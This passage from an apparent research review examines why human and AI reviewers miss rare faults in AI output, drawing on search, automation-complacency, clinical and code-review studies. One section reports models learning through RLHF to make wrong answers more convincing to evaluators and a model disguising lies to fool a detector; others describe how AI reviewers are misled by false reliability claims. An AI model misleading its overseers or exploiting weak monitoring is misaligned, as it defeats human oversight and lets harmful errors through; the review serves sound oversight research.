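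**Mind wandering.** A long run of displays without a target is boring. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The target appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 participants and 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, participants were asked whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. They received no feedback, so they could not learn of a mistake and then blame it on mind wandering.

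People were less accurate when their minds had wandered. On displays that contained a target, they also reported more mind wandering when targets were rare. When Dewis and colleagues compared statistical models of who found the target, the best one included mind wandering but not prevalence. They call this surprising but do not conclude that mind wandering explains everything, partly because the best models were usually only slightly better than the others.

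The caution is justified, and the paper's title claims more than its data support. For mind wandering to explain the low-prevalence effect, rare targets have to make people's minds wander more, but the best model for displays with a target also left out that link. In displays without a target, mind wandering did not clearly differ between the two groups. Mind wandering also made people slower to answer "absent" and increased their false alarms, whereas low prevalence makes people faster and reduces false alarms. Mind wandering probably adds to the misses, but it can't produce the whole pattern by itself.

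Fleck and Mitroff thought that people often notice the rare target just after pressing the "absent" key out of habit. They let another ten participants correct their previous answer. Before corrections, these participants missed 8% of the tools when half the searches contained one, and 27% when only 2% did. After corrections, they missed 4% and 10%, and the difference between those two rates could be due to chance.

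Later experiments did not support this. Peltier and Becker list two teams, including their own, that offered a correction key and still found the low-prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff had reasonably doubted that haste could cause misses in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. But the later results from the breast-screening clinic suggest that radiologists miss rare cancers for other reasons. An undo button may still help a user who approves an agent's actions by reflex and notices the mistake a second later.

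The mechanisms correspond to the three explanations of a miss as follows.

| Mechanism | What happens to the target | Explanation of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting early | The search ends before the person reaches it | Less checking effort |
| Higher activation threshold | The person passes over it as not worth a look | Less checking of that object, even if total time is unchanged |
| Stricter criterion | The person looks at it and dismisses it | Stricter criterion |
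| Mind wandering | The person searches without paying attention | Less checking effort, which a clock would not record |
| Hasty answer | The person notices it too late | None of the three |

An organisation that logs how long its reviewers spend on each output could detect early quitting, but not a raised threshold for flagging problems or mind-wandering, because in both cases the reviewer may spend the usual amount of time.

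### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Some reviewers, such as those supervising an AI agent as it works, watch a continuous stream of activity instead of judging one item at a time. Becker and colleagues' experiment with drifting letters resembles that job. Most of the targets that participants found were near the upper middle of the screen, which suggests that they kept their eyes in one place and waited for targets to come to them. When targets were rare, participants found only 37% of them.

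Older studies of vigilance had similar results. In the 1960s, Colquhoun and Baddeley showed people a series of circles and asked them to respond when one was slightly larger than the rest. People missed more of the large circles when they were rare, even though the displays changed automatically and nobody could end one early. In two more recent studies, people watched for targets among objects that slowly changed colour. Chan and Chan (2022) found a strong effect of rarity, but Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2018) found none. The second team suspected that it had shown targets too briefly in both conditions for a difference to appear.

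In these tasks, people look for the targets themselves. Automation research studies a situation closer to AI review, in which a machine does the work and a person has to notice when it fails. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) used a simple flight simulation with four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with faults on the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

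After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. When watching the gauges was their only task, however, people caught failures very well in both conditions. They could evidently recognise a failure, so they most likely missed failures because they were attending to the other tasks and put less effort into checking. Someone who approves an agent's actions in the middle of other work is in a similar position.

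Even the more reliable versions of that system failed often compared with a good AI system. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) studied a single failure in a session of otherwise correct operation. People handling several tasks were less likely to notice the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that people monitored highly reliable systems less well as reliability increased.

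"Complacency" implies that people checked less than they should have, but a missed failure does not prove that they did. In Lijo's model, checking less is the right response to a more reliable drafter, even though a larger share of the defects then gets through. To show that monitors are complacent, a researcher would have to record how often they look at the gauges and compare that with the best rate given the machine's reliability and the harm a failure would cause. The contrast between constant and variable systems still suggests that attention depends on how a machine's failures are spread over time as well as on how many there are.

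### Seeing a target and understanding one

The table of mechanisms has no row for poor discrimination, largely because experimenters pick targets that people can recognise when they look at them, such as a hammer or a letter T. Even the breast-screening study included only cancers that at least one expert could find.

A flaw in a program or an argument may have no visible sign. A reviewer can read every line of a function and miss that it accepts an expired password, because noticing this requires working out what the code does with a particular input. Reviewers could miss many such flaws even if the flaws were common.

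Rarity could reduce scrutiny of AI outputs more than it does in search experiments. Looking at one more object takes a fraction of a second, but following one more line of reasoning can take many minutes, so a reviewer who expects to find nothing saves much more time by stopping. But a reviewer who has to run the program's tests before deciding has some protection, since a failed test is conspicuous however rare it is.

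The targets in these experiments also aren't deliberately disguised. If an adversary makes the harmful part of an output look routine, a higher activation threshold will do more damage than it does in the laboratory, because the items that fall below it will include the harmful ones.

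## Planted-error tests of people reviewing AI work

Search experiments can't predict how many faults people will catch in AI output, so researchers have tested reviewers on output with known faults. Faults are far more common in these tests than in the stream with 10 harmful outputs in 1,000, and reviewers still miss many of them.

### Physicians checking AI-drafted messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts, or 22%, contained a significant error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*:

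- a typo in the name of a medication;
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 65% of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Five physicians (25%) flagged the child's diabetic emergency, but with so few physicians the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 9% to 49%.

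At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, while between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits, so at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. An organisation that treated edits as proof of review would have counted those physicians as careful.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. Their experiment could not test this, because every physician saw the same mix of sound and faulty drafts. They also mention overwork, which would explain the results as well.

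In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of AI models that check clinical notes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the catch rate in this experiment at about a quarter to a third for both omissions and objective errors. They also collected results from other review tasks, some with much higher catch rates. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists found an average of 62% of missing words that a reader could notice from the text alone, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. The tasks differ in many ways, but the pattern is consistent with people catching more faults when checking is easier.

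### Wrong advice among right advice

Other experiments give clinicians a case to solve and AI advice that is sometimes wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

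Physicians who received the flawed set chose the right diagnosis in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for those who received error-free advice. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice were right in about 62% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Their training did not fully protect them from the flawed advice.

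The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it is unclear how much of the gap is harm from wrong advice and how much is the missing benefit of good advice. Other studies suggest that wrong advice does cause harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy to significantly below baseline. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

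In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own. The wrong AI answers were the model's own mistakes, and the study invitation did not mention that there would be any.

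Average accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The published counts also allow us to separate the 736 decisions by whether the AI was right.

| AI's answer | Decisions | Physician right alone | Physician right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

The AI was wrong in 12.5% of the decisions, and the physicians reached the right answer in only a third of those. Of the 61 failures, 44 came from physicians who had also been wrong on their own, and 17 from physicians who had been right and changed their answer. Most of the misses therefore came from not knowing the answer, which is a problem of discrimination, or telling right answers from wrong ones. The physicians could do little about this during the study because they were told not to consult textbooks or colleagues.

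Deferring to the AI was also reasonable on average. Of the 219 decisions where only the AI or only the physician was right, the AI was right in 171. A physician who copied every AI answer would have been right 87.5% of the time, more often than the physicians actually were, but would have caught none of the AI's errors.

Physicians were much more likely to give up a right answer when the citations seemed to support the AI's wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the cited passages supported the AI's, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. Chanda and colleagues warn that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and that its presence can then take the place of scrutiny. However, these numbers are small, and the physicians judged the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those it had already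 persuaded may have read the passages more generously.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists worked with and without AI. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 of roughly 5,000 observations (0.6%), and only 12 of the 32 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Harm seems much rarer here, but these counts don't show how often pathologists caught the AI's errors, because that rate depends on how many errors the AI made. Twelve harmful adoptions would be about 2% of the AI's errors if it was wrong in a tenth of the observations, and about a quarter if it was wrong in 1%.

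### Programmers who test the wrong thing

Programmers can run the code they review, which should help them find defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, one that causes no visible failure. Sometimes they misread the evidence they did produce. How well they found defects varied substantially from task to task, but their confidence stayed the same.

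A record of the reviewers' activity would have shown plenty of checking, but they were running the wrong test, and more time on it would not have exposed the defect.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) compared 44 professional developers' work with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The developers knew the researchers would evaluate security, yet none wrote a fully secure program with or without Copilot, and many did not realise their code was insecure. Trust in AI cannot be the main reason, since they did no better without Copilot. They probably lacked the knowledge to recognise a secure program, and would have had the same difficulty when reviewing code.

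*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) cites an earlier experiment as finding that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. The paper also reports that 15 software engineers trusted AI-written security-critical code about as much as boilerplate, the standard code that programmers reuse across projects. According to the formal models, they should check the security-critical code far more closely, because an error there does more harm. Both studies looked at people writing code with an assistant, so they don't measure what share of faults reviewers catch in finished work.

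### When training rewards persuasion

Training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers harder to catch, even if no one intends this. Wen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method that trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. Human evaluators in the study had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The training made the model no better at the tasks, but it made the evaluators more likely to accept wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems.

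The model's wrong answers had become more convincing but not rarer, so rarity can't explain why evaluators missed more of them. Evaluators with more time might have caught more, but reviewers of AI output are often in a hurry too.

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, asked people and a language model to rewrite personal stories to fool software that classifies stories as truthful or deceptive. Both had to make an invented story look true, or a true one look invented. They had up to ten attempts and saw the software's classification and its confidence after each one.

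| Task | Success by people | Success by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie look true | 53% | 91% |
| Make a truth look like a lie | 52% | 4% |

The model also needed fewer attempts to reach its best disguise for a lie, averaging 2.4 while people averaged 4.2. But it failed to make truths look like lies, which suggests that it did not work out what the software was looking for. Pfründer and colleagues found that it made generic changes that signal truth in both tasks.

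Nobody in this experiment tried to tell the lies from the truths. Another 349 people read the stories, but they only rated whether each one followed realistically from a short summary, and they found the model's versions about as faithful as the originals. The results are therefore a warning for organisations that screen text with automated lie detectors, but they do not show that human readers would believe the rewritten lies.

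The sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues is a closer test of people facing deliberate harm. Its auditors did poorly even though they knew they were looking for sabotage.

### Doubting AI in general but believing the output

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 46% of developers distrusted AI output and 33% trusted it, although 84% used AI tools or planned to. Clinicians can be wary in practice too. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots of AI-drafted replies, clinicians used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they sent. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation were less cautious, and more than a third sent faulty drafts unedited. Even an edited draft may still contain its error, because the edit may only shorten the message or soften its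 tone.

People also lose confidence in AI when they see it fail. Earlier research on simple algorithms found that people stop using them after even minor mistakes and judge them more harshly than a human adviser, a pattern called algorithm aversion. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to such failures in a preregistered experiment with 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 for each success.

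| Failures seen in 10 attempts | Average bid | Break-even bid at that failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The break-even bid is the reward multiplied by the success rate that participants had just seen. Those who had seen nine successes in ten bid as if the tool would succeed only 54% of the time. They seem to have doubted the tool, though some may have disliked gambling or expected to write poor instructions for it. Participants also reacted weakly to the evidence. The break-even bid falls by 20 cents between one failure and five, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents.

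Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because failures on easy diagrams are more surprising. People bid an average of $0.23 when the failures were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of visible errors mattered more than whether a person would have found the task easy.

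The danger from an error can also affect how people judge an AI system. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, had people audit a simulated AI system that highlighted people near railway tracks. In the first experiment, 33 participants saw image sequences, two-thirds of which contained someone the system had missed. Across the three experiments, the strongest influence on ratings was where the people in the images stood relative to the tracks, even though the instructions said the system could not judge danger. Giving more weight to errors that could kill someone distorts an audit of accuracy, but it makes sense when a reviewer is deciding how carefully to check the next output.

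Doubt about AI in general does not necessarily make people doubt a particular output. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a study in which an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation. Similarly, a programmer may believe that AI code is often wrong but see nothing to question in the function on the screen. In truth-default theory, this belief would protect the programmer only if it came to mind as a reason to suspect that function.

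So people can start by doubting an AI system when they decide whether to use it, but start by believing its output when they read it. The bids in Anthis and colleagues' experiment measure the decision to use the tool. They cannot show whether participants would have noticed a faulty diagram, because the experiment pointed out every failure.

### What a run of correct outputs does

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings of how suspicious each one looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

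| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced readers more than half the time. The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a test with a reliable AI system would not have shown the difference between them.

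Every radiologist saw ten correct suggestions at the start, so the experiment cannot isolate their effect. That would have required a second group who met errors early on. The flight-simulator study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh made that kind of comparison, and people whose system had constant reliability caught fewer of its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. However, the participants were monitoring gauges, not judging mammograms or reading arguments.

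Errors could correct a reviewer's excessive trust in an AI system, but only if the reviewer notices them. Suppose a reviewer catches 3 of the 10 harmful outputs in a stream of 1,000 and never hears about the other 7. The reviewer will estimate the error rate at 0.3% when it is 1%. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who trusts the system this much will check less, notice fewer errors in the next 1,000 outputs, and then trust the system even more.

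### Few tests of rare faults

None of these experiments comes close to a fault rate of 1%.

| People | Share of AI outputs with faults | Result on the faulty outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 physicians editing messages | 22% | Caught about a quarter to a third |
| 46 physicians answering dermatology questions | 12.5% | Right in 34% |
| 22 physicians in Pakistan with flawed advice | 50% | Right in about 62%, by estimate |
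| 27 radiologists reading mammograms | 24% | Right in 20% to 46% |
| 577 adults bidding to use an AI tool | 10%, 30% or 50% | Detection not measured |

Among the experiments with people, only the bidding experiment varied the fault rate, and it measured willingness to use the tool. Lijo also varied the rate, to as low as 2%, but used an AI model as the reviewer. Comparing the rows can't replace a proper test, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in what counts as success.

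People can review very effectively when errors are common. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is consistent with people missing more errors when errors are rare, but a misheard word may also be easier to spot than a missing diagnosis.

Most studies also record too little to separate the three explanations of a miss. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (acting on it). Nearly all of the 18 studies in their table measure reliance, but only 2 examine scepticism and 6 examine verification. A study that measures only reliance can't show whether someone who acted on a wrong answer never doubted it, doubted it without checking, or checked and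 found nothing. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly finds that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures.

Nobody tests rare faults, probably partly because the tests would require so much reading. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 30% to 20%, researchers need about 290 encounters with a fault at each fault rate. If 22% of drafts contained a fault, reviewers would have to read about 1,300 drafts. If 1% did, they would have to read about 29,000, which for 20 physicians is 1,450 drafts each instead of 18. The breast-screening study by Evans and colleagues avoided much of this extra reading by adding its test cases to work that radiologists were already doing.

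Existing results show that reviewers can miss most faults even when faults are common, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. An organisation whose reviewers miss two-thirds of faults at a fault rate of 22% should not expect them to do better at 1%. How much worse they would do is uncertain. If their criterion rose by 0.8, as it did when tools became rare in Fleck and Mitroff's search experiment, and their discrimination stayed the same, a catch rate of one-third would fall to about 11%. The fall could be much smaller if the faults they still catch are mostly glaring, such as a drug name that does not exist.

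## Tests of AI models as reviewers

An AI reviewer does not get bored, and an organisation can start each review in a new session with no memory of earlier sound outputs. Mind wandering and habit should therefore cause fewer misses than they do in people. But experiments have found AI reviewers that believe what they read too readily, check too little when told that a system is reliable, or fail to tell harmful work from sound work.

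### Truth bias in models that judge people

Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, compared people with three AI models from 2022 and 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early version of Google's Bard. Across several prompts, people judged 59% to 64% of messages honest, while the models judged 67% to 99% honest. Much as truth-default theory describes, GPT-4 did not raise the possibility of deception when the prompt did not ask about honesty. An AI reviewer told only to look for bugs might have the same weakness.

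Much of this truth bias depended on the prompt. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) reproduces the earlier results for GPT-3.5. With a neutral prompt, GPT-3.5 caught about 1% of the lies and mistook 0.25% of the truths for lies. When the prompt said that half of the statements were deceptive, it caught 45% of the lies and mistook 22% of the truths for lies. Its criterion, c, fell from about 2.6 to 0.5, which means it was much readier to call a statement a lie. Its discrimination, d′, which measures how well it told lies from truths, rose only from about 0.5 to 0.6.

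Barkett and colleagues then tested newer models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them invented. They wanted to know whether reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, are less trusting. The table shows the share of reviews that each model judged honest, averaged over three prompts.

| Developer | Model without reasoning | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 (2025): 90.8% | o3 (2025): 54.5% |
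| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024): 66.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025): 44.8% |
| DeepSeek | V3 (2024): 55.3% | R1 (2025): 78.7% |
| Average | 71.0% | 59.3% |

The reasoning models did better on average, but the DeepSeek pair shows the opposite, and the models in each pair differ in more than reasoning. Three pairs are too few to establish whether reasoning helps. Barkett and colleagues say that reasoning models are still more truth-biased than people, but the reasoning models' average of 59.3% is at the bottom of the human range in Markowitz and Hancock's study.

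A model that flags more reviews as invented is not necessarily better at telling them from genuine ones. With the neutral prompt, o3 flagged 59% of the invented reviews and Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged only 33%. But o3 also flagged 25% of the genuine reviews, compared with Haiku's 8%, so d′, a measure of how well a model separates the two kinds, was about 0.9 for o3 and 1.0 for Haiku. When the prompt raised the possibility of deception, o3 discriminated much better, with a d′ of about 1.3 compared with Haiku's 0.5. Each of these rates comes from only 100 reviews, drawn from a 2011 dataset that the models may have seen in training.

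Models can also be far too suspicious. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, varying the type of statement, the share of lies and the persona they gave the model. Gemini judged 72% of statements about friends honest, but it judged that more than three-quarters of the people in cheating interrogations were lying. In one of the studies, it correctly identified 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths, according to a university news release, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025). That gives a d′ of about 0.2, close to the human average. Given 1,000 statements, 10 of them lies, a judge with those rates would catch about 9 of the lies and accuse about 797 honest people.

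The studies also show that a bias toward disbelief lowers accuracy when honesty is common. On interviews that people judge with more than 70% accuracy, Gemini's accuracy fell to 15.9% when lies occurred at a realistic rate, which Markowitz and Levine call an ecological base rate. People's accuracy usually rises as lies become rarer, but Street predicted that it would fall for people who expect lies.

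The most recent test, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), gave four models the main principles of one of seven deception theories, sometimes with passages from that theory's publications. The models were GPT-4o and Llama 3, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 2026. They made 39,200 judgements of 700 statements, about half of them lies, and were right 54.6% of the time. If exactly half the statements were lies, the models recognised about 63% of the truths and 46% of the lies, compared with human averages of 61% and 47%.

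Accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59% across theories, but the share of statements judged honest ranged from 32% to 88%, with the highest share under truth-default theory. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for judging statements when the evidence was weak, but no additional evidence. The added passages made no difference to accuracy.

These tests have included newer models, but none of the four studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models are not clearly less trusting either, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the most accurate and the most truth-biased of the four models in the latest study. Greater capability may not help much with detecting lies, because most statements contain few signs of lying. Reviewing AI work is different when the reviewer can look things up, because the reviewer does not have to rely on those signs.

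### An AI reviewer that decides how much to check

Lijo gave an AI reviewer that opportunity and counted how often the reviewer took it. The reviewer checked short financial briefs, each giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The correct figures came from reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from July 2026 onwards. These were too recent to be in the models' training data, so the reviewer could not rely on memory.

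Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the draft briefs, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them, such as a number from an earlier period or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had a tool that showed one line of a company's accounts at a time, so nine lookups covered a whole brief. According to its prompt, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

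When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer followed this calculation closely. At 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, where checking everything and checking nothing came out almost equal in the calculation, it checked every line in 54% of reviews. At 10% and above, it checked every line in every review. Lijo's search model predicts a gradual increase in checking, but the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews.

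Partial checks would have been useful. In a separate test with a fixed number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A single lookup found the wrong figure about twice as often as checking a random line would have. But by Lijo's estimate, making one lookup instead of none or nine would have saved less than a minute per draft at an error rate of 2%, and about four minutes at 5%.

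Lijo's main experiment tested misplaced trust by using the same 40 drafts in three conditions. Twelve of the drafts (30%) contained a wrong figure. In one condition, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. In the other two, Lijo told it that only 3% of drafts contained errors, and in one of these also instructed it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified.

| Information given to the reviewer | Average lookups, out of 9 | Wrong figures missed, out of 12 | Share of all briefs sent with an error |
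|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of 30% (true) | 9.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Error rate of 3% (false) | 1.9 | 9 | 22.5% |
| Error rate of 3%, with the warning | 2.1 | 7 | 17.5% |

The false figure led the reviewer to make 7.2 fewer lookups per draft on average, and the reviewer let through three-quarters of the errors. In the prompt's units, the reduced checking saved about 21 minutes per draft and caused an average loss of 135 minutes.

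The cause was less checking, not a stricter criterion or poorer discrimination. Across the three conditions, the reviewer looked at a line exposing an error 20 times and corrected the error each time. It missed the other 16 errors because it never looked at a line exposing them.

The warning barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. It seems to have acknowledged the warning but still used the figure to decide what to do. Lijo cites a study of AI code review by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which removing misleading information restored detection, but warning against it did not.

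The reviewer's decision to skip the checks was reasonable given the incorrect information it had received. At an error rate of 3%, skipping the check would lose an average of 18 minutes per draft, less than the 27 minutes needed for a full check. In another part of the experiment, Lijo told the reviewer nothing about the drafter, and it checked every line of all 20 drafts.

By the same calculation, a reviewer that correctly learned that 1% of outputs were harmful would check nothing if each missed harmful output meant a loss of 10 hours, and everything if the loss were 1,000 hours. An organisation that deploys such a reviewer therefore has to state this loss correctly as well as the error rate.

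This is a prediction, because the experiment did not measure misses at low error rates. Among the drafts where the reviewer knew the true error rate, none contained an error at 2% and only one did at 5%. The study also tested only one reviewer model on one kind of task, with costs written into its prompt, and a reviewer without stated costs might behave differently. The planted errors may have been easier to find than natural ones. The reviewer caught 89% of figures taken from another company, which left a visible duplicate in the draft, and 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error when it had at least one lookup.

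Lijo had planned to test natural errors too, but the drafter made none in 140 briefs. This puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence, low enough that the review was unnecessary at these stakes. Using Haiku to draft and Sonnet to review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the brief alone, without improving the result.

### How surrounding text changes an AI code reviewer's verdict

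Lijo's reviewer could settle any doubt by looking at the accounts. Finding a security flaw by reading code is harder, and in this task information about the situation affects what a model concludes as well as how much it checks. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same code with different surrounding text. They varied the description of the code's author, the wording of the task and the result of an earlier scan. Their main test set contained 435 vulnerable pieces of code and 435 safe counterparts.

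The wording of the task had the largest effect. One prompt stated that recognising safe code prevents delays from false alarms, and another stated that missing a vulnerability can lead to a security breach. Averaged over the eight models, the second prompt raised the hit rate by 25 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 26 points compared with the first. The models were more likely to flag code whether or not it was vulnerable, and they often changed a verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw.

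Almost all of that difference came from the reassuring prompt, which lowered the hit rate by about 25 points compared with a neutral instruction. The warning about breaches barely changed it. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the models may already treat a missed vulnerability as serious, so a reminder adds little. The practical danger for an organisation is a prompt that stresses speed or the burden of false alarms.

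A stricter criterion can still be the right response to such a prompt if false alarms really do serious harm. An author's experience can also be relevant to the base rate. Shahriar and colleagues argue that none of this context should matter in a security analysis, which seems too strong. More seriously, the models could barely tell vulnerable code from safe code. When the researchers varied the description of the author, 49% to 55% of the models' flags were correct. Random flagging would have been correct 50% of the time, because half of the code was vulnerable.

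Context had more influence when the evidence was harder to interpret. Changing the description of the author moved the hit rate by an average of 17 points on flaws that require reasoning about what a program does, compared with about 9 points on flaws with a recognisable pattern. Street's adaptive lie detector theory predicts the same in people.

An average can also hide some of the influence. Claude Sonnet 4.6's hit rate hardly changed with the description of the author's security experience, but it flagged 12 vulnerable pieces of code only with one description and 15 only with the other. Some of those differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

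The test was also harder than much real code review. The models could not run the code, and the answer format limited their explanations to ten words, which may have restricted their reasoning. They might do better with more time and tools.

### Finding what is missing

A code reviewer is shown the faulty code, but some outputs are harmful because of what they leave out, such as a safety report that omits a failed test. Fox and colleagues tested whether AI judges could find omissions in clinical notes. They gave each judge the transcript of a consultation and a note meant to record it.

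The researchers corrected notes against the transcript, then made flawed versions of them. They removed a fact in 293 of the flawed versions and added or changed one in 202. They then measured how often a judge scored the flawed version below the corrected one, counting ties as half. A judge that guessed would score 50%.

Across eight designs, the judges scored 79% to 94% on added or altered content and 50% to 63% on omissions. Fox and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because the judges could compare a statement in the note with the transcript, but had no particular statement to compare when asked whether anything was missing. They cite an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, on which language models found inserted text much more easily than deleted text.

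In practice, a judge has only one note to review, with no intact version for comparison. Under those conditions, the best scoring design flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Designs that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. Rewording the question, combining eight answers and using software to improve the prompt mostly changed how likely the judge was to flag any note, complete or not.

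Detection improved when the researchers changed the task. One method first lists the facts established in the transcript and then checks whether each is in the note. Another gives the instructions for both steps in a single prompt.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scoring judge among the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
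| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| Fact-by-fact check in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |

The two new methods are about equally good at distinguishing notes with omissions from notes without them. The single prompt catches more omissions because it flags more readily, but both methods miss most of them. If 10 notes in 1,000 had an omission, checking each fact separately would catch 2 or 3 and raise about 27 false alarms. Neither method could reliably find an omission when another part of the note restated the missing fact. The researchers also had to change the thresholds when they moved from their benchmark to real notes.

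This result complicates the distinction between poor discrimination and less checking effort. The original judges had inspected everything, in the sense that they had read the whole note and transcript. But they had not compared the two fact by fact, and without that comparison they could not tell complete notes from incomplete ones. An instruction to be thorough would not necessarily make them compare the facts.

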